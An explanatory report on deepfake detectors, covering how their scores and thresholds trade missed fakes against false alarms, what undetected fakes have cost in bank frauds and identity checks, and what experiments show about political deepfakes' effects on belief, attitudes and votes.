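# Deepfake detection: why missed fakes matter and how detectors are evaluated

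## What does a deepfake detector decide, and how can it be wrong?

A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording made or altered with artificial intelligence to pass as genuine. The name combines "deep learning", the branch of AI behind the technique, with "fake". It dates from November 2017, when a Reddit user posted fabricated intimate material in which software had replaced one person's face with another's. A deepfake detector is software that judges whether a recording is a deepfake by examining the recording itself. Online platforms can use detectors to screen uploads in bulk, and forensic examiners can use them to check a single disputed file.

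A detector can be wrong by passing a fake as real or by flagging a genuine recording as fake. Which error does more damage depends on how the detector is used. How often each error happens depends on both the software and a setting that its operator chooses.

### What counts as a deepfake

Face swapping replaces a person's face in existing footage but keeps the pose, lighting and background. Reenactment keeps the face but makes its expressions follow another person's performance. Lip-sync editing changes only the mouth, to fit a new soundtrack. Voice cloning turns typed text or someone else's speech into speech that sounds like a particular person. Many newer generators produce a whole image or video from a written description, without any existing footage. Forgers can combine these methods, for instance by matching lip movements to a cloned voice. They can also make fakes in real time with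 tools such as DeepLiveCam, which swaps faces in a live webcam stream and is covered in the multilingual test set *BabelFake* (2026).

Researchers use the word "deepfake" more narrowly than this range suggests. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025), in *What Exactly is a Deepfake?*, used a language model to help review 826 papers and found a stated or implied definition in 659. Of those definitions, 628 covered the transfer of one person's identity onto another, and only 39 covered wholly invented people. Many detectors are similarly biased towards faces, so they may be unable to judge a generated picture of a burning building.

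At the other end, there is no sharp boundary between deepfakes and ordinary editing. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale that runs from cropping and colour changes, through retouching and removing objects, to fabricating words or deeds. The European Union's AI Act requires professional users of AI to label deepfakes, and therefore needs a boundary somewhere on that scale. Under its definition, a deepfake must resemble existing people, objects, places or events and falsely appear authentic or truthful. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), colour correction, noise reduction or even removing a passer-by may be too minor to count, but heavy AI editing of the background in a news photograph may well count. Content can be a deepfake even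 if nobody intends to deceive, and the Commission's list of deepfakes includes a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating the staff.

Where this line is drawn determines which of a detector's answers count as errors. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 detectors on 100 deliberately hard images. Its fakes included real photographs that a phone's AI tools had edited in one small area. A detector that passes such a photograph as real has missed a fake according to the benchmark's labels, but if the edit was trivial, the answer may be correct by the Commission's standard.

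Some misleading media involve no AI. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) discusses "cheapfakes" and "shallowfakes", which people make with simple splicing, cropping or Photoshop-style tools and which can be as persuasive as deepfakes. Putting a false caption on a genuine clip is even simpler. If someone puts the wrong date on footage of a real flood, the footage is still real, and a detector that calls it genuine is correct. Gazis and colleagues count some deceptive reframing of true footage as a kind of deepfake, but that definition is broader than what a detector can test. From here on, "fake" means a deepfake as defined in the opening sentence, and a miscaptioned genuine clip counts as genuine.

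### What detectors look for

Developers train most detectors by showing a neural network many recordings labelled "real" or "fake" and adjusting it until its output separates the two groups. The network may come to rely on traces in the pixels, such as a seam where a swapped face meets the hair, misshapen teeth, or light that falls the wrong way. Other detectors break an image down into coarse and fine repeating patterns (its frequencies), because the enlarging step inside many generators leaves regularities that camera images lack. In video, detectors can also use flicker between frames and lip movements that don't match the sound. Some methods look for biological signals, such as the timing of blinks or the faint change in skin colour with each heartbeat. More recent detectors start from a large model that has already learned general visual features from a huge image collection, and train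 a classifier on those features. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* that this helps with some unfamiliar generators. But if the fakes in the training data differ from the real images in subject or style, the classifier may learn that difference instead of signs of fakery.

Any of these traces can be missing from a fake. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) points out that a generator leaves no seam when it synthesises the entire frame. High-resolution generators can now imitate the biological signals too. Compression by a platform or a video-call service can erase the traces that remain.

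General vision-language models, which take pictures and text and answer in text, now also serve as deepfake detectors. A user uploads a picture and asks whether AI made it. *Beyond Generation* (2026) tested six such models on AI-generated faces, without reference images for comparison. Two of them, GPT-4o and Seed 1.6, were right 58.3% and 56.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On faces from the generator Gemini 3, the six had an average detection rate of 50.4%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its score is a poor guide to the newest models. Deshmukh and colleagues tested seven more recent models on a hard set of 79 fakes and 21 genuine images, and some still failed badly. Llama 4 Maverick flagged only 13 of the fakes and none of the genuine images, while GLM-5.2 flagged 71 of the fakes and all 21 genuine images.

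### From a video to a verdict

Suppose a platform checks a twenty-second clip in which a mayor announces her resignation. (The figures here are invented.) The software picks out 20 frames, finds the face in each and crops the picture around it. A classifier turns each crop into a number between 0 and 1, where higher means more likely fake, and the software averages the 20 numbers to get the clip's score, 0.62. Other designs analyze the frames as a sequence, or compare the picture with the soundtrack, but they also usually produce a score.

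The detector calls an item fake if its score is at or above a threshold. If the platform has set the threshold at 0.5, the detector calls the mayor's clip fake, but with a threshold of 0.7 the same score would let the clip through as genuine.

A detector's score between 0 and 1 is often not a probability. The mayor's 0.62 means a 62% chance of a fake only if the detector is calibrated, so that about 62% of the items with that score are fake. Commercial tools also report their results in different forms, so Deshmukh and colleagues had to convert the outputs to one scale before they could compare detectors at a common threshold of 0.5. TruthScan gives a number from 0 to 100. Neural Defend gives a label and its confidence in that label. A confidence of 0.9 can accompany the label "genuine", which corresponds to a fake score of 0.1, and anyone who reads the 0.9 as a fake score will wrongly conclude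 that the detector flagged the item.

Now let the platform test its detector on 100 fakes and 100 genuine clips, with the threshold at 0.5. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Detector says "fake" | Detector says "genuine" |
|---|---|---|
| **100 fakes** | 80 caught | 20 missed fakes |
| **100 genuine clips** | 10 false alarms | 90 correctly passed |

The miss rate is the share of fakes that the detector labels genuine, 20 out of 100, or 20%. The false-alarm rate is the share of genuine clips that it flags as fake, 10 out of 100, or 10%. Accuracy is the share of correct verdicts across both groups, 80 + 90 out of 200, or 85%.

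Raising the threshold to 0.7 makes the detector flag fewer clips. If eight of the fakes it used to catch, including the mayor's clip, and eight of the false alarms score between 0.5 and 0.7, the detector now misses 28 fakes and raises only 2 false alarms. The miss rate rises from 20% to 28% and the false-alarm rate falls from 10% to 2%. Accuracy is still 85%, because the detector still classifies 170 clips correctly (72 fakes and 98 real ones), so someone who saw only the accuracy would think nothing had changed.

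A detector has to trade missed fakes against false alarms as long as some fakes score lower than some genuine clips. Each threshold gives the detector one pair of error rates, called its operating point. The ROC curve plots all of these points, and the area under it (the AUC) is a common headline figure for detectors. A better detector has less overlap between the scores of fakes and genuine clips. Moving the threshold leaves that overlap unchanged and only shifts errors from one group to the other.

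Real detectors land at very different operating points even when the nominal threshold is the same. These are three of the results that Deshmukh and colleagues obtained at 0.5, converted from rates into counts:

| Detector | Fakes missed (of 79) | Genuine images flagged (of 21) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality Defender (commercial) | 13 | 2 | 85% |
| Hive AI (commercial) | 55 | 0 | 45% |
| dima806_ai_vs_real (open-source) | 0 | 19 | 81% |

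The open-source detector missed no fakes because it flagged 98 of the 100 images. Its 81% accuracy is barely above the 79% a program would get by answering "fake" every time. With only 21 genuine images, one more false alarm raises the false-alarm rate by almost five percentage points, so the table is better evidence of how differently the tools behave than of their exact error rates in use.

### Names for the two errors

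Researchers use different names for the same detection error. "Positive" refers to the class they set out to find, and "negative" to the other. Deshmukh and colleagues make "fake" the positive class, so a missed fake is a false negative, but other researchers make "real" the positive class, which turns the same mistake into a false positive. Biometrics, the recognition of people by face, voice or fingerprint, has a third set of terms because its systems decide whether to let someone in. An impostor who gets through is a "false acceptance", and Lin and colleagues use that term for deepfake detectors when they write of reducing "false acceptance rates". In speaker verification, even "miss" can mean the opposite error, in which the system rejects a genuine speaker.

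| Term from here on | What happens | If "fake" is positive | If "real" is positive | In biometrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed fake | Detector calls a fake genuine | False negative | False positive | False acceptance |
| False alarm | Detector calls a genuine item fake | False positive | False negative | False rejection |

So a "false-positive rate of 2%" in a vendor's brochure could mean that 2% of genuine recordings trigger an alarm or that 2% of fakes get through, and the buyer has to find out which. From here on, "fake" is the positive class. The detection rate, which many papers call recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of fakes that the detector flags, or 1 minus the miss rate. Some papers use "specificity" for 1 minus the false-alarm rate.

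### What an unflagged recording shows

A clip that the detector doesn't flag may still be fake. In the invented test, the detector passed 110 clips at the 0.5 threshold, and 20 of them (18%) were fake. At 0.7, it passed 126 clips, and 28 of them (22%) were fake.

A detector's failure to find manipulation can be some evidence that a recording is authentic. Jia and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they say it is none. In the invented test, half the clips were genuine, but among those that passed at the 0.5 threshold the share was 82%. The strength of the evidence depends on how often the detector misses that particular kind of fake. Hive AI missed 70% of the fakes in the hard set and flagged no genuine images. Starting from even odds, a pass at those rates raises the chance that an image is genuine only to about 59%. If a detector passes a new generator's fakes exactly as often as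 genuine recordings, the chance stays at 50%, and Jia and colleagues are right. A person with an unfamiliar clip seldom knows which generator might have made it, and so cannot tell which of these cases applies.

A pass also covers only what the detector examined. A detector that analyses faces cannot tell whether the voice on the soundtrack is cloned. A score for the whole image can come out low when AI has altered one small patch of a real photograph, which is why Deshmukh and colleagues call such edits the hardest family in their set. Deepfake detectors do not check for cheapfakes or false captions. Lin and colleagues worry that if platforms attach warnings to the items they catch, users may trust everything without a warning.

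Evidence that a recording is authentic has to come from something other than the detector, such as a signed record of how someone made and edited the file. Jia and colleagues note that even a valid record does not establish that the event in the picture took place.

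## What do undetected fakes cost in fraud and identity checks?

An undetected fake does no financial damage until someone acts on it, for instance by sending money or opening an account. The loss then depends mostly on how much the deceived person can spend and how soon anyone notices. The two best-known corporate cases show how much an undetected fake can cost, but the public accounts of them mention no detector, so we can't tell from them how much of the money one would have saved.

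### A payment ordered by a supposed executive

This kind of fraud usually begins with a written message from someone posing as a senior executive. The message asks an employee who can make or order payments for an urgent, confidential transfer. The fraudsters later use a cloned voice or face to settle the employee's doubts. The employee sends the money to accounts the fraudsters control, and they move it elsewhere before anyone speaks to the real executive.

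Arup, a British engineering group, lost about HK$200 million (US$25 million) to a deepfake video call in Hong Kong in early 2024. A finance employee received a message about a confidential transaction and found it suspicious. According to Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026), which retells the case without naming Arup, the employee then joined a video conference in which a fake chief financial officer confirmed the request. Hong Kong police said the other participants were also fake, and that the fraudsters had probably prepared the footage in advance from existing videos. The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office. Arup later confirmed that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images, and said its computer systems were intact.

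The employee's check was to distrust an odd message until a familiar person confirmed it, but the fraudsters faked that person too.

The Italian case followed the same pattern but involved about four times as much money. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), citing two unnamed sources, reports that fraudsters took €95 million (about $108 million) from Fideuram, a private bank that belongs to Intesa Sanpaolo, the largest lender in Italy. In February 2026, Fideuram's chairman received a WhatsApp message, apparently from Intesa's chief executive, asking for urgent help with an overseas transaction. According to Il Post, the message implied that technical problems kept Intesa from acting itself. The chairman then received a phone call in the voice of a senior lawyer he knew personally. The sources say the callers had cloned that voice with AI.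 Emails that seemed to come from the lawyer's firm gave the account details, and the chairman told his finance director to pay.

Il Post notes that sums near €100 million are normal for such operations, and Fideuram manages about €450 billion, so the amount itself was not a warning sign.

Much of the money was recovered, so "lost €95 million" overstates the damage. The lasting loss is probably between €36 million and €40 million. Reuters reports that Fideuram quickly noticed irregularities in the transfers and alerted banks and authorities abroad. Reuters' sources said roughly €53 million was recovered and €36 million was missing, which leaves €6 million unexplained. il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l'IA truffate tre banche* (2026) also reports €36 million missing, but says €59 million was recovered. It lists more than €40 million blocked in China and €13 million frozen in Portugal, which together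 roughly match the €53 million Reuters reported. An excerpt from La Stampa's *Banche, truffa con l'Ai* puts the loss at €39.5 million.

Fideuram's safeguards did not stop the money from leaving. The order passed through a second person, the finance director, but he was acting on an instruction from his real chairman. A phone call backed up the WhatsApp message, but the fraudsters controlled both channels. The alarm that worked went off after the money had left. Reuters, Il Post and il Giornale don't mention a detector, or any call back to the chief executive or the lawyer on a number the bank already had.

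The only deepfake to detect was the voice on the phone, because the WhatsApp approach and the e-mails were reportedly written messages. Software would have had to analyse the call on the chairman's own line while it was in progress. A warning then might well have stopped the fraud, because the lawyer's voice made everything else seem genuine. A detector that screens uploaded videos or the bank's video meetings would never have received the call's audio.

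Milan prosecutors are investigating two other frauds that used cloned voices, il Giornale reports. In one, a bank manager authorised about €24 million in transfers in May 2026. In the other, a smaller bank lost about €2 million. Both banks recovered part of the money, and investigators have so far found no link between the three frauds. In 2025, according to Reuters, fraudsters who imitated an Italian minister's voice persuaded a businessman to send nearly €1 million, which he later got back.

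### An investment sold by a familiar face

In an investment scam the victim pays willingly, often many times. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), based on complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), describes how the cryptocurrency version usually works. Scammers make contact through social media, advertisements, text messages or dating apps and soon move the conversation to a messaging service. They introduce the victim to supposed experts, then to a fake trading platform that displays invented profits. The victim invests more, sometimes with borrowed money. When the victim tries to withdraw, the scammers demand "taxes" and "fees", and disappear once those payments stop.

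Scammers can use deepfakes at two points in this sequence. In the advertisement, a deepfake can make a celebrity or well-known executive appear to recommend the scheme. In the relationship, a live face swap on a video call can make an invented friend or lover seem real. Hong Kong police said in October 2024 that they had arrested 27 people over a scam that used fake relationships. Its members posed as attractive women, used deepfakes when victims asked for video calls, and steered the victims into fake cryptocurrency investments. The police said the scam took in more than US$46 million.

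The two uses call for different detectors and produce different losses. A platform that screens advertisements can examine the celebrity clip before anyone sees it, but one missed clip can reach thousands of people, and several may lose their savings. A face swap on a private call deceives one person at a time, and usually no platform is checking the picture. In both versions, the scam then continues mostly through text and a fraudulent website, which a deepfake detector can't assess, so the early fake may be the only part it can catch.

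Not every such scam depends on a deepfake. The FBI says scammers often use AI to generate thousands of different written conversations. If a detector blocked the celebrity video, a plain advertisement or a message from a stranger would still draw in some victims, so the missed fake doesn't account for the full loss.

### A synthetic face in a remote identity check

Banks and other companies that open accounts online often ask an applicant to photograph an identity document and then film their face. Software compares the face with the photograph on the document. It also runs a liveness check to confirm that a living person is in front of the camera, for instance by asking the applicant to turn their head.

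To defeat this check, an attacker needs a stolen or forged document and a synthetic face that matches it. The attacker can play the fake on a screen held up to the camera (a presentation attack) or feed the video into the app in place of the camera's signal (an injection attack). Injection avoids the glare, screen edges and odd patterns that appear when one device films another, so a liveness check that looks for those traces will find none. An attacker using a live face-swapping tool can also turn their head when instructed, and the fake face will turn with it.

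When a fake passes an identity check, the company gains a customer who does not exist or who is really someone else. The loss comes later, when the attacker takes out a loan and never repays it, or uses the account to receive money from victims of other scams. In the second case, the bank that accepted the fake may lose little, while the loss falls on people who have never dealt with that bank. Fraud statistics will then probably include the scam but not the identity check that made it easier.

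When Hong Kong police disclosed the Arup fraud in February 2024, they gave one of the few official counts of deepfakes that passed facial recognition checks. Fraudsters had used eight lost identity cards to make 90 loan applications and 54 bank account registrations, and deepfakes had fooled the facial recognition software at least 20 times. Calculating a miss rate would also require the number of deepfakes the software stopped. In November 2024 the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network warned that banks were reporting more suspected deepfakes, particularly altered or AI-generated identity documents. A detector built for forged document photographs may fail on synthetic live faces, and vice versa.

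Remote job interviews also serve as identity checks. The FBI describes interviews in which the speaker's lips do not quite match the voice, or a cough is heard but not seen. In 2025, losses reported in employment scam complaints that mention AI came to almost $13 million. The FBI doesn't consider that a significant sum and explains that the impostors generally want access to private computer networks. What they do with that access could cost an employer far more, but those losses would be recorded under another category, if at all.

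### What the FBI's $893 million counts

In 2025 the FBI received 22,364 complaints that it classed as "AI related", 2.2% of all complaints. Their losses came to $893,346,472, or 4.3% of the $20.9 billion total. Many people take the $893 million as the cost of deepfakes. AARP, an American organisation for older people, describes it as losses "tied to AI-related scams" and gives voice cloning and deepfakes as its examples.

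The FBI counts a complaint as "AI related" if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", which covers much more than deepfakes. The category would include complaints about e-mails written by a chatbot and, on a literal reading, complaints about a fraudulent fund that promised to trade with AI but used none. The FBI does not publish a separate total for deepfakes.

| Complaints that mention AI, 2025 | Number | Reported losses | Average loss |
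|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0 million | $145,100 |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | $224,100 |
| Confidence and romance | 626 | $19.0 million | $30,400 |
| Employment | 691 | $12.6 million | $18,200 |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | $1,700 |

Investment scams make up 71% of the losses. Only 135 of the complaints fall under "business email compromise", the FBI's category for frauds like the one at Arup, in which someone poses as an executive or business partner to redirect a payment. Some of those 135 involved only AI-written emails. The category that most clearly involves voice cloning is the "distress" scam, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to these scams.

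The breakdown by crime type is also incomplete. The FBI assigns each complaint one type, but the AI-related complaints listed by type total only 13,496, with losses of about $799 million. The list omits almost 8,900 complaints and $95 million in losses, so the shares and averages here are approximate.

The $893 million figure also leaves out some losses to deepfakes, because people who never realised that a voice or face was fake have no reason to mention AI, and many victims file no complaint at all. The FBI compares total investment losses of more than $8 billion with the $632 million in complaints that mention AI, and concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That is plausible, but the gap doesn't demonstrate it, since scammers may have used no AI in much of the remainder. The true cost of deepfake fraud to Americans could be well below or well above $893 million.

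The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, recorded $7.9 billion in losses to investment scams in 2025, according to AARP. That total covers investment scams of every kind, so it doesn't measure losses from deepfakes alone. It also can't be added to the FBI's total, because a victim may report the same loss to both agencies.

### Growth rates and the $40 billion forecast

Official figures do not yet show how fast AI-related fraud is growing. In its tables for victims aged 60 and over, the FBI notes that it did not record the "AI related" label in 2023 or 2024. The steep growth rates being quoted come largely from companies that sell identity checks. One of them, Sumsub, reported that deepfakes in North America rose by 1,740% between 2022 and 2023. The starting point was small. In an earlier release, Sumsub reported that deepfakes had risen thirteenfold, from 0.2% to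 2.6% of the fraud it recorded in the United States.

A vendor's count also includes only the fakes that the vendor caught among its own customers. The count rises when the vendor improves its detector or wins a client that attracts more fraud, even if attackers are doing nothing new, and falls when attackers switch to a generator that the detector can't recognise. It doesn't measure losses, because the attempts it counts were blocked.

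The most repeated forecast has a similar problem with its starting figure. Deloitte's Center for Financial Services, part of a consultancy that advises banks on fraud, predicted in 2024 that generative AI could push US fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027. People often repeat this as $40 billion lost to deepfakes. But the $12.3 billion can hardly be an estimate of deepfake fraud, because it is close to the $12.5 billion that the FBI reported for internet crime of every kind in 2023, when the FBI had no separate label for crimes involving AI.

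Two more years of FBI data allow a rough test of Deloitte's $40 billion forecast for 2027. Total reported losses rose to $16.6 billion in 2024, then by 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025. At that pace, they would reach about $33 billion in 2027, and reaching $40 billion would take growth of 38% a year. Deloitte's number is therefore high but not absurd as a forecast for all reported internet crime. If it covers only fraud that victims connect with AI, those losses would have to grow to 45 times their 2025 level in two years.

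### Why a few losses dominate

Average losses in the FBI's table range from $1,700 to $224,100, but single cases can be far larger. The transfers out of Fideuram totaled $108 million, more than three times the combined losses in all 135 AI-related complaints of business email compromise. The €36 million still missing, about $41 million at the same exchange rate, also exceeds those combined losses.

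The size of the loss depends more on the victim's authority than on the quality of the fake. A fraudster who deceives a grandparent with a cloned voice can take that person's savings. With a recording of a different person, the fraudster can use the same software to deceive a chairman who can transfer €95 million on his own instruction. Fraudsters can also choose whom to call, which gives them a strong incentive to put their best work into deceiving the few people with that authority.

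Routine checks are cheap by comparison. Suppose that confirming a payment by phone costs a bank €20 in staff time (an invented figure). The €36 million would pay for 1.8 million such calls, or a thousand a day for nearly five years. The extra call is easy to justify for very large transfers. In 2024, a Ferrari executive stopped a similar impersonation with a single personal question. For a €50 payment, however, the call would cost 40% of the amount it protects, so the balance between the two errors depends on the amount at stake and how often fakes occur.

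Famous cases are a poor guide to the typical loss, because newspapers report frauds like the €95 million one at Fideuram in February and seldom report the clumsy voice clone that someone hung up on. Averages also give little idea of how large a loss can be. The FBI's average of $224,100 per AI-related business email compromise is about a fifth of one per cent of what Fideuram lost.

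## How far do undetected fakes mislead the public?

Nobody can add up the harm from a political fake the way a bank can add up its losses from fraudulent payments, because ballots are secret and voters seldom know what persuaded them. Warnings about such fakes usually claim that people believe them, that they change attitudes or votes, and that they lower trust in genuine news. Experiments solidly support the first claim. The second is partly true, since a fake can lower a politician's ratings, but there is no good evidence that one has changed an election result. The evidence for the third is weak.

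### Belief

Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, compared a deepfake with the same lie in other formats. In autumn 2020 they showed 5,724 Americans a news feed modelled on Facebook's, with real stories about the Democratic primary candidates. Some feeds also contained an invented scandal about one of the candidates, Elizabeth Warren, as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a written story or an impersonator's skit. The feed carried no warning, much as if a platform's detector had missed the fake. The video deceived 42% of those who saw it, the audio 44% and the text 42%, according to *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, a summary from Lucas's university, WashU. Putting the lie on video made no measurable difference to how many people it deceived.

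The same people then tried to pick out the deepfakes among eight news clips. About 89% recognised a fake in which Donald Trump announced his resignation, but only 21% recognised one in which Hillary Clinton made a mild point about her opponent's tax plan. Forgers therefore face a trade-off between making a fake sensational and making it believable.

Newer fakes fool more people about whether a recording is real. Amacher, Banner and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security*, showed 632 Americans a real or an AI-generated speaker arguing for or against an invented housing measure. Of those who saw an AI-generated speaker, 58.7% thought the video was real and 16.4% identified it as a deepfake, even though the researchers had told them it might be one. Across both kinds of video, 56.5% of the guesses were "real", so participants accepted the synthetic speakers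 slightly more often than the human ones. But these videos argued for an opinion, so people who mistook a synthetic speaker for a person did not necessarily come to believe anything false about the world.

People can also doubt a video and still absorb its claim. In *Beyond Credibility*, Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025) showed each of 802 Austrians one of four posts about Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. One was a genuine interview clip about Christian values. The other three falsely suggested that she wanted only, or mainly, Christian refugees from Ukraine: the genuine clip with a false caption, a cheapfake that spliced in words from other interviews, and a deepfake with a voice imitator and altered lips. Participants rated the deepfake the least credible of the four, but it still raised agreement with the false claim.

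| Version shown | Agreement that she favours Christian refugees (1–7) | Rating of her integrity (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine clip | 3.47 | 4.06 |
| Genuine clip, false caption | 3.87 | 3.85 |
| Cheapfake | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| Deepfake | 4.01 | 3.54 |

Compared with the genuine clip, the cheapfake raised belief in one false statement by 0.44 standard deviations and the deepfake by 0.30. These are small to moderate effects, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Belief in three other false statements about the EU's treatment of refugees did not differ significantly between the clips.

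### Attitudes and votes

Most experiments measure how people rate the politician in the fake. Nieman Lab reports that in an early version of the Warren study, the deepfake lowered her rating by about 4.5 points on a 100-point scale compared with no exposure. This effect was not significantly larger than that of the text, the audio or an ordinary attack advertisement. In the Austrian experiment, the deepfake lowered von der Leyen's rating by about half a point out of seven. Only the deepfake's ratings differed significantly from those for the genuine clip, but the deepfake's and cheapfake's ratings did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that AI did more damage than splicing.

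Other results conflict with the finding that video is no worse than text. In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) tested 2,085 people and found that fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal substantially damaged reputations, while text-only fakes did not. Weikmann and colleagues cite work by Dan in which the target was an invented politician and the damage did not depend on the editing technique. An unknown politician may be easier to harm than Warren, since most participants probably already had an opinion of her. In *Beyond textual disinformation*, Hameleers and van der Meer (2026) tested 982 Americans and found no general advantage for images over text, although real footage in a false context was more credible on one of their two topics, the Russian invasion of Ukraine.

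In 2021, Michael Hameleers and three colleagues surveyed more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults three times over about a week. Their deepfakes showed Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the rioters who stormed the US Capitol, and Sybrand Buma, a moderate Dutch Christian Democrat, verbally attacking immigrants. Most participants doubted the videos, but their opinions of both politicians still fell, most of all among the politicians' supporters. Petrova (2026) reports in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* that the drop had largely faded by the end of the week. Fact-checks made the videos less believable but did not restore the politicians' ratings.

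Evidence on votes is much weaker. Amacher and colleagues conclude that deepfakes influenced potential voters "just as effectively as real media", because opinions shifted by similar amounts after both. Their measure can't support that conclusion, because it recorded the size of each person's change but not its direction, so a viewer put off by the video counted the same as one persuaded by it. They also had no control group that watched no video, so some of the shift may come from asking people the same question twice. Finding no difference between deepfakes and real media also doesn't show that their effects were equal.

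An Irish experiment came closer to measuring votes. In *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream*, a first-year undergraduate quickly made political deepfakes with easily available online tools, and researchers tested them on 443 people. The targets included the deputy prime minister, Simon Harris, and the opposition leader, Mary Lou McDonald. PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters but may not beat plain text* reports that the intention to vote for one of the two fell. Participants were surveyed soon after seeing a fake, and some may have changed their minds again before any election.

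### Trust in genuine news

A study published by British researchers in 2020 directly tested how deepfakes affect trust. It used a 2018 BuzzFeed video in which a synthetic Barack Obama insults Donald Trump, before the comedian Jordan Peele appears and reveals that he supplied the voice. The researchers randomly divided 2,005 people into three groups. One group saw 4 seconds of the deceptive opening, another saw 26 seconds, and the third saw the whole video, including the reveal. The researchers then asked whether Obama had ever used the insult. In the groups that saw the short clips, 15% and 16% said yes, compared with 17% in the group that saw the reveal. The short clips left more people unsure (35% and 37%) than the full video did (28%).

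People who were unsure also reported less trust in news on social media, but the resulting effect on trust was tiny. In the researchers' model, the deceptive versions raised the share of unsure people by 8.5 percentage points, and being unsure was associated with a trust score 0.175 points lower on a four-point scale. Multiplying the two gives an average loss of about 0.015 points. Even that may overstate the harm, because the comparison group had just watched an explanation of deepfakes, which could have raised its trust, and because a little less trust in news on social media may be sensible.

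People do reject genuine recordings. In the second task set by Barari and colleagues, 50% of Republicans but only 20% of Democrats judged a real leaked clip of Obama hinting at a post-election deal with Russia's president to be authentic. For a real clip of Trump urging caution about COVID-19, the figures were 81% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats. Partisanship explains much of this. To attribute the rejections to deepfakes, the researchers would need to compare participants with people who had never heard of deepfakes, and by 2020 such people were hard to find.

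*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) describes how people in wartime Sudan dismiss truthful material as AI-made, and finds that political identity best explains this. Politicians can exploit such doubts by claiming that a real recording is fake. Researchers call the benefit they gain the liar's dividend.

### Counts from real elections

Participants in an experiment have to watch the fake, but most voters in an election may never see it. Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, ran a detector over images from 187,778 posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit in the week of the vote. It flagged 5.9% of them. On X the share was 7.9%, but the flagged posts drew only 0.5% of all views, and politically harmful fakes drew 0.1%. About half the flagged images were harmless or unrelated to politics. Realistic fabricated scenes were rarer, but they drew more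 views than most other political categories.

In a hand-checked sample, this detector missed 22% of the fakes and flagged 0.8% of the genuine images. If those rates held for all the posts, about 6.6% of the images were fake, and about one in eight flagged images was genuine. Correcting for these errors barely changes the overall picture, but the view counts leave out every fake the detector missed, which is a bigger problem. If the most convincing fakes were also the hardest to detect, harmful fakes could have drawn well over 0.1% of views. The counts also cover only images, not cloned voices or fake videos.

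The available counts for the US midterms of November 2026 cover campaign advertisements. By early October, Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, had found far more than in any earlier cycle. Ten days later the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had counted more than 220, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026). *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) puts final spending at more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 cycle, with 90% of the ads from Republican-affiliated groups. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure. The spending suggests that campaigns expected the ads to work, but it doesn't show whether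 they did. It is also little guide to the effect of covert fakes, because their makers don't buy television time.

One of these ads shows how hard it can be to say what a political fake misleads people about. In March 2026, the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee released a video in which James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, appears to read his own old social media posts aloud and adds "So true". Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) explains that he never recorded it. The American Prospect's *American politics inundated with AI deepfakes* (2026) notes that the words "AI Generated" appear in tiny type in a corner. A viewer who misses them is deceived about the recording and the "So true", but not about the posts. A detector could correctly label the video fake, but that would not settle whether Talarico still holds the views in those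 posts.

### Cheap edits and willing audiences

*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that political misinformation isn't mainly an AI problem. They examined every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in elections around the world in 2024, and found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. They estimated that producing something similar to each of the other 39 with actors, voice impersonators or Photoshop would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

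People also make plenty of misleading media without AI. The News Literacy Project, an American educational group, found that these "cheapfakes" appeared seven times as often as AI-made content in misinformation about the 2024 US election. In India, someone cut "not" from a speech so that the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi seemed to predict his opponent's victory. In 2018 a clip of a child's kidnapping spread through India on WhatsApp and set off mob attacks that killed at least nine people. The clip came from a Pakistani child-safety film, and someone had removed the ending, in which an actor explains the message.

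Kapoor and Narayanan think that demand for fakes matters more than supply. People seek out claims that fit what they already believe and scrutinise them less, so a crude fake is enough for them, while opponents will reject even a perfect one. Additional fakes therefore mostly compete for the attention of the same partisans. A count by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, is consistent with this view. According to VICE's *Did AI deepfakes change the 2024 US election*, the institute found only 27 AI-made items that went viral during European elections in 2024, mostly among people who already agreed with them.

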